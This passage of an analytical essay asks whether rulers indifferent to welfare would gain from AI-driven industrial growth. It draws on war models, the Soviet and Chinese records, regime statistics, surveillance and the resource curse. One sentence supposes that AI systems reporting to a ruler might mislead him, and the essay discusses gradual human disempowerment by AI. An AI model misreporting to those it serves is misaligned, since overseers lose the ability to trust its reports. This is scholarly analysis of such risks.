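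This result is much better for slower growers than the two-year lead suggests, but it assumes a single round of fighting. An attacker with four times the output could attack repeatedly, replacing its losses faster than the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that several rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, though they have not explored this in depth. A more detailed model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also finds that growing armies help the attacker at first and the defender later.

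Garfinkel and Dafoe also think technology can change the function itself, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. If a state only reinvests more, it gets more of the same weapons, and its rival may be able to hold it off by covering every gap in its defenses. Better technology might give the state weapons that make those defenses irrelevant, so a lead in technology is more dangerous than an equal lead in quantity.

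Missiles follow a different pattern, in which more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Suppose A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying the missile it targets, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting. The expected number of hits is then Q × A × (1−P)^(D/A). With P at one-half and Q at 1, 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce 50 hits, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 500. A defender could escape this only by filling the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could do so without the interceptors getting in each other's way.

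Drone swarms might favor either attackers or defenders. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a defensive swarm might fill the airspace around a ship or factory in a way that missiles couldn't. Larger swarms would probably help attackers at first, and nobody knows whether defenders would eventually catch up. This gap in the evidence matters because drones are the kind of weapon an automated economy could mass-produce.

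Finding flaws in software resembles the invasion. If a system has ten hidden flaws and each side finds two at random, the attacker has on average 1.6 that the defender hasn't found. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5, and if the defender finds all ten, the attacker has none. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders benefit only if they invest. Leading technology companies probably will, but a state's factories may depend on small suppliers that don't.

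*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models cyber defence against attackers who can use AI to wear down the defences. Larger defences give attackers more to wear down, so the defender's investments may start out more effective than the attacker's but lose that advantage as they grow. This result applies to the next unit of spending, so it doesn't rule out the eventual safety in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it could make reaching that safety much more expensive.

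### Nuclear deterrence

A state losing a production race may not need to match its rival if it can destroy the rival's cities. The missile formula gives a rough estimate of how many interceptors the rival would need to remove that threat. Suppose the poorer state has 100 nuclear missiles and each of the richer state's interceptors has a one-in-two chance of stopping a missile. With seven interceptors per missile, or 700 in all, there would still be a better-than-even chance that at least one missile got through. Cutting that chance below 1% would take 14 interceptors per missile.

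A fourfold lead in output would hardly make such a defence attractive, since the poorer state could respond by building more missiles, though a hundredfold lead might. This calculation favours the defender because it assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If the same decoy worked against all of them, building more would not help. The richer state might do better to find and destroy the missiles before launch, which would depend more on sensors than on the number of factories.

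Other weapons might give weak states a similar power to retaliate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Releasing a pathogen doesn't require a large industrial base, though a state that released one might also kill its own people.

Deterrence protects a state's homeland better than its distant interests. A threat to destroy an invader's capital is believable when the state's survival is at stake, but much less so over a distant island or a claim to a mine. A faster-growing power might therefore take a great deal without attacking its rival's homeland.

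### Preventive attack and sabotage

A rival that expects to lose later has a reason to fight now. In the two-state example, the state that built only weapons led 100 to none after the first period but trailed 200 to 400 after the second, so its best moment to attack came early. The growing state could promise to leave it alone, but it could not prove that it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Garfinkel and Dafoe summarise the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that states feel more threatened when attack is easy, and so are more inclined to strike first. They also report the contrary view that easy attack makes the outcome of war less predictable, which may restrain cautious leaders.

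*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* combines these effects in a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any wars are large. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A moderate advantage for attack would also be expensive for a state that looked after its people, because it would have to divide its output among arms, factories and welfare.

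The attacker's motive also matters. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), an invader damages the territory it is trying to seize. Fighting harder leaves it less to win, which strengthens the defender. This effect protects a country from a conqueror that wants to use its factories, but not from a rival that only wants to stop the factories from multiplying, since that rival wants to cause the damage.

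Such a rival could also try sabotage. In June 2025 Ukraine used lorries to smuggle 117 drones close to Russian airfields, some thousands of kilometres from the front, and damaged long-range bombers worth far more than the drones. An automated economy would have similar weak points, because in von Neumann's model losing one essential good stops growth in everything that needs it. A few chip plants might therefore matter more than hundreds of warehouses. An economy running every plant around the clock would have no idle capacity to replace the loss, and if similar AI systems ran all the plants, one flaw could affect many at once. Binder says that in 2026 models were already good enough at hacking for the US government to place temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

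If output doubled every year, sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would reduce its lead from four times to about 2.8 times. Spare plants in different places would limit the damage but slow growth. The fastest-growing economy is therefore likely to be fragile, and a state that accepted slower growth in exchange for duplicate suppliers might be harder to defeat.

### Casualties

A ruler who doesn't mind losing soldiers has an advantage when soldiers are scarce and neither side can win without heavy losses, because such a ruler can keep up an attack that a more careful government would call off. In Vietnam, the communist side lost many times more people than the United States did and still outlasted it. But governments that care about their soldiers also accept heavy losses when the stakes are high. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, the Allies suffered several times more casualties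 than the Germans at the Normandy landings and kept going.

If robots did the fighting, both sides would mostly lose machines. The advantage would then shift from states that tolerate deaths to states that produce more, because they could replace lost machines faster. A government that cared about its people could order an attack that would lose 10,000 drones as readily as an indifferent one could.

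Robots would not protect civilians, however. A government that cares about its people might give in if a rival with a smaller economy threatened to burn one of its cities. A ruler indifferent to their welfare would be hard to coerce this way, so a rival would have to threaten his factories, his weapons or his own life, which he would still want to keep.

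## Checking whether rulers indifferent to welfare have built more

The growth argument holds only if rulers who withhold goods from their people turn those goods into factories and get faster growth in return. No past economy ran without workers, so history can't settle what would happen in an automated one. But several governments have held down consumption to build industry. Economists have studied the Soviet Union under Stalin most closely, and they still disagree about how much it gained from doing this. Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, ranks it just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century and attributes this mostly to planned investment. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, estimate that a typical Russian born in 1928 would have been slightly better off if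 the pre-revolutionary economy had continued on its course.

### Feldman's model

In 1928 the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman published a theory of why a poor country should build machines before consumer goods. His model has two sectors, one making machines and the other making consumer goods. A new machine can go to either sector but can't move afterwards. If each machine in the machine sector makes *a* new machines a year, and a share *e* of those stays there, the sector grows at a rate of *e* × *a*. The consumer sector eventually grows at the same rate, because all its machines come from the machine sector.

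Suppose a country has 100 machines, 10 of which make other machines, and each of those 10 makes half a machine a year. The table shows how many machines make consumer goods if planners use a tenth or half of the new machines to make more machines.

| Years | A tenth returned | Half returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 109 | 104 |
| 7 | 127 | 128 |
| 10 | 147 | 173 |
| 20 | 239 | 947 |

Consumers are never more than about 5% worse off under the second plan, and from the seventh year they are better off. A planner who cared only about consumption might well choose it, so a high investment rate is poor evidence that a ruler is indifferent to welfare. The result depends on having a worker for every new machine. The model also leaves out wear on the machines, and including it would make the early sacrifice larger.

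### Output, consumption and deaths in the 1930s

Allen estimates that Soviet planners raised the share of machinery going back into heavy industry from 7% in the 1920s to 23% by the mid-1930s. According to Cheremukhin and colleagues, between 1928 and 1940 production of pig iron grew 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine tools twentyfold, while agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 74% to 54%. They estimate that output per head rose 80%. Allen's estimate is lower. He finds that total output rose 72% from 1928 to 1939, and output per head rose by less because the population also grew.

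In Allen's reconstruction and another recent one, private consumption per head rose by about a quarter in these years. Historians had long thought that ordinary people's consumption fell slightly. Consumption rose even though real wages fell in most urban jobs, because millions of peasants moved to the cities, where even a worker on a falling wage consumed far more than a villager had in 1928. Allen also reports that life expectancy rose by three years for men and five for women during the decade. If he is right, the Soviet state did not simply take from consumption to pay for investment, because both rose together.

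These averages leave out the coercion and mass deaths. Collectivisation forced peasants to give up their land and animals to collective farms and to deliver grain at prices set by the state. Most estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 range from five to nine million, and the secret police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Allen attributes the famine to how the government distributed food, because the calories available per person in 1932 were almost the same as in 1929, when there was no starvation on that scale. This comparison makes 1932 look more normal than it was, because his own figures show about 2,500 calories per person a day in the late 1920s and only about 2,000 in both 1929 and 1932.

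### Whether coercion raised growth

To separate the effects of investment and coercion, Allen built a fifty-equation model of the Soviet economy, based on Feldman's, and ran it under different policies. One version has collective farms. Another keeps the New Economic Policy of the 1920s, under which peasants farmed for themselves and sold in markets. In both, factories have soft budgets, meaning that the state covers their losses so that they can hire workers who cost more than they produce. In the third, factories hire only workers who produce at least as much as they cost, as capitalist firms do.

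| Share of machinery returned to heavy industry | Collective farms, soft budgets | Peasant farms, soft budgets | Capitalist hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 270 | 285 | 241 |
| 12% | 294 | 304 | 253 |
| 17% | 322 | 324 | 269 |
| 23% | 365 | 348 | 290 |

(The figures are simulated output in 1939, in billions of 1937 roubles. Actual output was 201 in 1928 and 345 in 1939.)

With capitalist hiring, raising the share from 7% to 23% adds 21% to output in 1939. Soft budgets add another 20%, because they gave jobs to people the farms didn't need. Collectivisation adds only a further 5%, mostly by driving peasants into the cities faster, and it reduces output at each of the three lower investment rates. Allen finds that collectivisation added almost as little to the stock of machines, so it would have been of little use even to a ruler who wanted steel and didn't care about consumption.

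The comparison with peasant farming depends on Allen's assumption that agriculture would have grown steadily without collectivisation, which gives his hypothetical peasant economy much more food. Soviet leaders had turned to force because peasants were not selling enough grain to feed the cities. If peasants had continued to sell too little, coercion would have contributed more than 5%.

Cheremukhin and colleagues instead compare Russia in 1885–1913 with the Soviet Union in 1928–40, measuring how far each economy was from one in which labour and capital moved freely to wherever they were most productive. In their 2013 working paper, they find that most of these distortions grew sharply until 1935 and then shrank, while productivity stayed generally below its trend before the First World War. Compared with a continuation of the Tsarist economy, Stalin's policies left people worse off by the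 equivalent of 24% of their consumption from 1928 to 1940 and better off by 16% after that. Someone alive throughout would have lost 1% overall, before counting repression. Feldman's model predicts this pattern of early loss and later gain, but the early loss is far larger than in the example above.

In Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, the same economists agree with Allen that the main contribution of Soviet policy was to move people and capital from farms to factories, and that collectivisation did great harm. They disagree with him about productivity, which they think the policies damaged in both farming and industry.

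Much of the remaining dispute is about how Russia would otherwise have developed. Allen thinks it would have stagnated, as other wheat exporters did when prices collapsed between the wars, and that Japan's success was too unusual to serve as a standard. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich note in *New Russian Economic History* that Russia significantly underperformed advanced economies throughout its history. This is compatible with Allen's ranking, because he mainly compares the Soviet Union with countries that were equally poor in 1928. On either account, the Soviet case is much stronger evidence that heavy investment can raise growth than that ruthlessness does.

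### Why Soviet growth stopped

Soviet growth was rapid again after the Second World War but was slowing by 1970, and by 1985 output per head had stopped rising. Allen's explanation begins with labour. While the countryside had workers to spare, managers could staff each new factory, and output grew as fast as the stock of machines. For about four decades, the Soviet Union therefore grew somewhat like the AK economy. Then the spare workers ran out, and the share of jobs left unfilled on factories' main shifts rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. In the 1970s a Soviet planning official reported that at least a tenth of new equipment stood idle for lack of workers.

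The harm from a labour shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. Economists often use a value of 1 for rich countries, but Martin Weitzman estimated 0.4 for Soviet industry. Suppose that machines and workers each start with half the weight in production and that the number of workers is fixed. With an elasticity of 1, every doubling of machines raises output by 41%. With 0.4, the first doubling raises it by 30% and the second by 13%, and the total increase can never exceed 59%, however many machines are added. A government in that position could keep taking more from its people to build machines and gain almost no extra output.

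Full automation would remove this cause, since robots would act like an endless supply of spare workers. The Soviet collapse therefore does not prove that forced investment would fail in a fully automated economy.

But Allen doesn't think labour was the whole problem. He argues that Soviet factories could have replaced workers with machines much more easily than the figure of 0.4 suggests, and that the economy behaved as if they couldn't because planners wasted the investment. They re-equipped old factories instead of building new ones and spent huge sums opening mines and oilfields in Siberia. He estimates that the arms race, which took many of the best researchers away from civilian industry, could explain up to half of the fall in growth. Robots would not stop a government from investing in the wrong places, and they might let it do so on a much larger scale before anything forced it to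 stop.

### The Great Leap Forward and East Asia

China made the same kind of mistake much faster in the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. The government tried to catch up with industrial countries within a few years, and pushed investment to about 44% of national income in 1959, by official figures. Villagers had to melt their pots and pans into steel in backyard furnaces, and much of the metal was useless. Local officials who feared punishment for poor results reported a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state based its share of the grain on these false reports. Between 15 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed, and in 1961 the economy shrank by more than a quarter.

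The leaders' indifference to hunger contributed to the economic failure because they missed a warning that a government answerable to hungry people would have received early. In an automated economy, sensors could count grain and steel without relying on frightened officials. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that a very capable AI could learn how much timber a chair needs without asking the carpenter, but would find it much harder to learn how much anyone wants the chair. If that is right, an indifferent ruler would have an easier planning problem than a caring one, since he needs only the first kind of information. He would still have to find out whether the machines he ordered were worth having, and the people or AI systems reporting to him might have reasons to mislead him.

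Elsewhere in East Asia, high investment went with rapid improvement in people's lives. Liao points out in *Industrialization Before Liberal Democracy, Part I* that South Korea industrialized under the military rule of Park Chung-hee and Taiwan under a one-party government. South Korea raised investment from roughly a tenth of output around 1960 to more than a third by 1990, while life expectancy rose from the mid-fifties to about 71. These governments were repressive, but they spent heavily on schools and needed healthy, literate workers for their export factories. Their record is evidence that authoritarian states can invest a great deal, but it is poor evidence that indifference to welfare helps them do so. Under full automation, a similar government might have less reason to spend on schools, because its factories would not need educated workers.

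### Statistics on regimes, growth and industry

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the dictatorships that industrialised and forget those that only decayed. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so comparing the years before and after would count ordinary recovery as an effect of democracy. The study therefore controls for each country's recent output history and permanent characteristics. It estimates that becoming a democracy raises output per head by about 20% in the long run, or about 0.7% a year if spread over 25 years.

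The true gap may be larger, because dictators can invent their growth figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compares reported growth with satellite images of lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies report a larger increase in output than democracies do. The results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. With that much overstatement, a government that claimed 5% growth a year for 20 years would report an economy 2.7 times its original size when the real one had only about doubled.

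Persuasion's *The Myth of Authoritarian Efficiency* describes the democratic advantage as modest but robust. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* reports research that found no clear growth penalty for autocracy as such, and warns instead about personalist rule, in which one leader dominates the state. Dictatorships that work through a party have also been more likely than democracies to have spurts of very fast growth. This could matter more than average growth over decades in a contest that one spurt might decide.

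Heavy industry is a closer match than GDP to what an industrial explosion would multiply, and autocracies have the better record in it. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, measured rail freight, energy use, iron and steel production, and manufacturing's share of output, with some of the data going back to 1816. They scored each country on its accumulated history of democracy and compared it with itself at other times. Their estimates imply that if one of two identical autocracies became about as democratic as Britain in the 1950s, then 15 years later the one that stayed autocratic would carry about 49% more freight by rail and get about 3% more of its GDP from manufacturing. It would also make 24% more iron and steel, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

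Gerring and colleagues suggest that autocrats fear losing wars more than elected leaders do, can seize land for a railway or a dam, and depend on narrow elites who profit from industrial subsidies. They warn that this does not imply faster growth in income per head, because some industrial projects are expensive failures and democracies do better at education and productivity. Their tests also show that democracies have higher wages and more public spending.

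Full automation would reduce democracies' growth advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the extra growth to more investment in capital, schooling and health, and the last two would matter much less to production if machines did the work. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) attributes the growth of the early industrial nations to their liberal institutions, especially secure property and freedom of contract. Robots would not make property any safer from a dictator, so private investors would still have a reason to build elsewhere. The state could avoid this problem by owning the machines itself, but it would risk repeating the Soviet planners' mistakes.

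Max Roser argues that much of the confusion about regimes comes from mixing two kinds of growth. Poor countries can grow fast by adopting existing technology, and recent decades suggest that autocracy is not necessarily an obstacle to that. Rich countries have to wait for new technology, and nearly all of them are democracies unless they live on oil and gas. An industrial explosion would resemble the first kind of growth in one respect, because most of the work would be building more copies of known machines. That makes the fast growth of some autocracies more relevant here than it would be to an ordinary forecast for rich countries.

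### The case for an authoritarian advantage

In January 2026, on *ForeCast*, the podcast of the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian regimes could reach human-level AI after their rivals and still achieve industrial dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, had already warned that power could shift away from democracies if authoritarian countries built industry faster, either by saving more or by ignoring environmental rules. Authoritarian countries may also be more willing to build factories despite local objections. If so, an authoritarian state could reach human-level AI a year or two late and catch up by building faster.

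China and the United States differ in the direction this argument predicts. China invests about 40% of its output and the United States about 22%. In 2024, China added around 430 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States about 50. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China that year, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Environmental reviews of large American projects took four and a half years on average from 2010 to 2018, which is usually contrasted with Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in under a year. An American law passed in 2023 limits these reviews to two years.

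Americans can also resist the robots themselves. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how striking dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment and Senator Josh Hawley called for a ban on self-driving cars and lorries. A dictatorship can break a strike, but a ruler who fears that mass unemployment will lead to revolt might slow automation for his own safety.

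The figures are weaker evidence than they look. China has far more factory workers than the United States. Per 10,000 manufacturing employees, it had 470 robots in 2023 and the United States had 295, while South Korea, a democracy, had more than 1,000. Chinese investment also includes a great many flats, which statisticians count as capital although they serve people and produce nothing. And the extra investment has not bought unusually cheap growth. With official growth of 5% in 2024, China invested about eight points of output for each point of growth, and so did the United States, with growth of 2.8%. If China overstated its growth by Martínez's 35%, the Chinese figure would be nearly eleven. (His estimate is for autocracies in general, and some economists think China's numbers are better than that.)

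Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) gives a better reason to take the argument seriously. China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan, and its firms are competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy and commercial drones. An authoritarian state can evidently innovate as well as copy. But living standards have risen enormously under the same government, so China's success is evidence about authoritarian rule and high investment, and very little evidence about indifference to welfare.

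### Output withheld from the public is not always invested

Rulers can spend what they keep from the people on luxuries, the military and internal security, so it is a mistake to assume that all of it goes into factories. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for three decades, built palaces in his home village and a runway there that could take Concorde. North Korea spends about a quarter of its output on its armed forces, by American estimates, and remains one of the poorest countries in Asia. Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) links the Soviet stagnation after 1970 partly to the diversion of vital resources to the military. In 2017 China spent nearly a fifth more on internal security than on external defence, according to the researcher Adrian Zenz.

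Suppose a caring state gives 50% of its output to its people, spends 10% on arms and police, and invests the remaining 40%. An indifferent ruler gives his people only 20%. He spends another 20% on arms and police because he has more enemies, and 10% on palaces and monuments. He invests the remaining 50%, but a fifth of that goes into projects that produce nothing, so his useful investment is also 40% of output. If the two countries have equally good machines, they grow at the same rate, even though his people's share of output is 30 percentage points smaller.

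The growth argument may not depend on how the typical dictator performs, because among many indifferent rulers, one might be frugal, secure and ambitious enough to outgrow the rest. Automation might make such a ruler more likely if it protected him from coups and gave him accurate information about his factories. But the strongest caring government would likewise be the one that invested most and wasted least, so comparing the best indifferent ruler with an average democracy would exaggerate the advantage of indifference.

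## Checking whether technology favours ruthless rule

A ruthless government that grows no faster than its rivals could still outlast them if new technology made it harder to overthrow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a general version of this worry from MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that competition forces states to adopt whatever works, "whether or not it is good for people". This would mean that a seemingly useful invention can reduce human wellbeing by making unequal states more competitive.

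### What a systematic tendency requires

Most major technologies have helped both rulers and their opponents, so it is easy to find examples for either side. Railways, for instance, carried newspapers as well as troops sent to put down strikes. If 40 inventions each had an even chance of helping tyrants more than free societies, about 20 would help tyrants more. A list of those 20 would not show that technology favours tyranny overall.

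To show that technology systematically favours ruthless rule, someone would have to choose the technologies before looking at their political effects, find that most of them helped ruthless rulers more than other rulers, and explain why. The kind of help would also matter, since a technology might keep tyrants in office longer without helping them defeat gentler states.

Maas faces a similar problem in *No True Scotland*, where he collects premodern societies whose technology developed in surprising directions. He asks whether the collection is just a list of trivia and answers that the cases should still carry some weight, because they suggest that societies had more options than people assume. A few cases can refute the claim that a technology always produces one kind of society, but they can't show which kind it usually produces.

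Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, defends the study of long-run patterns in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says someone who noticed that the tides follow the Moon would have been right to take the pattern seriously before anyone could explain it. But the longest patterns in technology and politics conflict. Dafoe says the typical person probably became less healthy and worse off after the agricultural revolution, which also brought inequality and warfare. By contrast, democracy spread after industrialisation began. In 1800 no country let all its adults vote, and by 2000 more than half of all countries had elected governments.

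Two transitions are too few for statistics, but they suggest that technology's effect depends on what rulers need from people. Force works much better for taking grain from farmers than for getting engineers to think.

### Costly and cheap weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Tanks and bombers therefore strengthen the state, while rifles and hand grenades strengthen its opponents. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because the musket worked fairly well and almost any country could make it. By 1945 only three states could fight a large war, down from five in 1939, and he expected the atomic bomb to leave subject peoples with even less hope.

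He was wrong about subject peoples, because nearly all of Europe's colonies in Asia and Africa became independent over the next thirty years, some after guerrilla wars against states with tanks and bombers. An expensive weapon protects a ruler from revolt only if he can use it on the rebels, and an atomic bomb is useless for policing a village. Cheap weapons don't always weaken rulers either, since the absolute monarchs of Prussia and Russia armed their soldiers with muskets. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reviews a model of early states that considers whom a weapon helps rather than what it costs. In the model, monarchies tend to arise where military technology favours looters, such as raiders on horseback.

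The sociologist Stanislav Andreski suggested another measure in the 1950s, the military participation ratio, which is the share of the population that a society uses in war. Rulers who need many soldiers have to offer them something, so he expected a high ratio to make societies more equal. The First World War fits this well. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily around wars of mass mobilisation.

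Mass armies seem to be one way that people win rights and a share of wealth, but they don't always bring rights, and people can keep their rights for at least half a century after the armies have gone. Hitler and Stalin raised enormous armies without giving their soldiers any political rights. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote from anyone, although its top tax rate fell from 70% to 28% over the next 15 years.

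Autonomous weapons would undermine Orwell's rule, because a cheap weapon would no longer need a willing person to use it. If 100,000 rebels face 1,000 guards and everyone has a rifle, the rebels have a hundred times as many usable weapons. If both sides instead fight with autonomous drones that cost $500 each, and each rebel can spare $100, the rebels can buy 20,000 drones. A ruler with $1 billion can buy 2 million, a hundred times as many as the rebels. Orwell did say that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it.

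Technology that spreads power can also do great harm. Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might equally have returned the world to barbarism. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a danger of this kind that would directly favour callous groups. If AI made blackmail and extortion easier, reckless groups would gain the most, because a group that values many lives, including its own members', can't credibly threaten to destroy them. Most other mechanisms favour whoever is rich or already in power, whatever their character. Extortion has limits, though, because a group that relies on threats gives everyone else a reason to unite against it.

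### Cheaper surveillance and the people who obey orders

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and about twice as many informers. At Binder's central estimate of the cost of human-level AI, 700 servers costing about $300 million could do all the staff's work except tasks such as making arrests. The servers couldn't replace an informer married to a suspect, but monitoring the suspect's phone might provide similar information.

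*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities suppress unrest. The researchers combined government purchase records with data on AI companies and local unrest, and found that authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether it worked, they compared how much unrest followed weather that usually encourages protest. There was less in areas that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

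This is much better evidence than a list of repressive technologies, because it compares places within one country and shows how repression can fund innovation. But it covers only one technology under one government, and a fall in protests could mean either that people are frightened or that they are content. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a companion study by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import such systems from China, especially in years of unrest. They did not show the same preference for AI from the United States, which suggests that the seller matters as well as the technology.

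Rulers and protesters also learn from each other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* describes how China's leaders studied the revolts in Egypt and Tunisia, which protesters had organised partly online, and responded by investing more in internet surveillance. A study that ended in 2011 might have concluded that the internet favoured protesters.

The Stasi's failure also shows the limits of surveillance. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The government had assembled police and soldiers, but they did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The government would have known more about the marchers with better surveillance, but that would not have made anyone more willing to shoot them.

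Robot soldiers would remove that obstacle. Suppose that an order to fire on a crowd depends on 100 officers, each of whom independently has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is only 13%. If machines replace all but three of the officers, it rises to 94%. In reality, refusals spread from one officer to another, and a single refusal may not prevent a massacre. Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that harms the population too much risks a mutiny. Engineers could design robots that refuse unlawful orders, but a ruler who wanted to give such orders would not choose them.

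### Rulers who no longer need their people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices, enforce laws and fight. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to run schools, and one that relies on willing taxpayers has a reason not to anger them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that these reasons would weaken if machines did all this work, even under the same constitution.

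Binder's comparison with oil states rests on the same idea. He also recalls Leontief's expectation that workers would become unnecessary, as horses did once farms and armies had engines. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, but those protections help them only if someone enforces them.

Luke Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, extends the comparison to any powerful actor that replaces its workers with AI, including a company. Such an actor would get no return on educating or employing people, so he expects it to stop investing in them. A longer 2025 series of the same name, by Drago and Rudolf Laine, adds that whoever held power at the time might keep it permanently, because nobody else could rise through talent or work. Carvalho goes further and suggests that elites would have a reason to reverse the public education and other reforms of the twentieth century, and no reason to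 support a universal basic income. They might eventually see no point in other people existing. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, and his closest parallel is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is often cited alongside these warnings, but its scenario differs from ruthless rule because nobody needs to plan a seizure of power. Politicians keep their posts while AI systems advise them, draft the laws and run the offices, until even the politicians have little control. Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with the obvious remedy of sharing out the income from machines. Citizens who live on government payments lose their economic influence over the state, while the state gains influence over them.

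The main objections concern the path to such a world. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. Mass unemployment might cause strikes or bring an anti-automation government to power while people still had bargaining power. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* thought it implausible that AI would become able to do every job without becoming dangerous in itself, or that a few owners would stay equally powerful for long.

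### What oil revenue does to accountability

Oil states are the best available test of what happens when rulers need their people less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those most reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil states differ from others in many other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead compared countries with their own past, as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause dictatorship.

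Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to block democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the ruler receives the money directly. A government that taxed thousands of independent machine owners would still have to bargain with them, though not with everyone else. A government that owned the machines would be much more like an oil state.

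Institutions matter too. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* attributes the damage to patronage and competition for oil money. It argues that institutions can limit the harm by making officials act impartially, but that reforms fail if they ignore the interests that keep bad institutions in place. Norway is the usual example of success and is often contrasted with the Congo, but the reader of *The Intelligence Curse* pointed out that the two countries differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove much. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It also still depends on its workers and taxes their wages, so its success doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people.

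Comparing Qatar with Equatorial Guinea is more revealing, because both are autocracies that depend largely on oil and gas. Life expectancy is about 80 in Qatar and in the low sixties in Equatorial Guinea. Qatar gives its citizens free schooling and health care although it depends very little on their taxes. Foreign workers, who make up most of the population and do most of the work, have far fewer rights. Qatar needs these workers as a group, but they have little bargaining power because it can replace and deport any one of them.

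### Technologies and institutions that spread power

In Carvalho's summary, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson conclude from a long history of inventions that technology does not automatically make most people richer. Whether wages rise depends on the technology and on institutions, including workers' ability to strike and bargain. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports their account of computing, which was at first so decentralised that it bordered on anarchy. From the 1970s, companies increasingly used computers to automate work and cut labour costs. Acemoglu and Johnson blame this partly on weak pressure from workers, unions and regulators.

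Acemoglu and Johnson make a strong case against the idea that a technology has fixed political effects. But strikes work because employers need workers. Acemoglu and Johnson did not expect AI to create a workless future, so their argument doesn't show that the same institutions would survive one. People would have to rely more on votes, courts and property rights, which depend less directly on anyone's usefulness.

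Some technologies may help people cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) proposes that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to be good for people overall. It points to a long trend towards larger groups, from tribes to cities to global trade, but that trend also includes empires, whose soldiers cooperated very effectively. Its search for tools that help agreement more than coercion is more useful. Examples include trusted mediators and hardware that can verify an observation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that AI diplomats could find bargains that human negotiators would miss. Tyrants could also use such tools, for instance to agree to return each other's dissidents.

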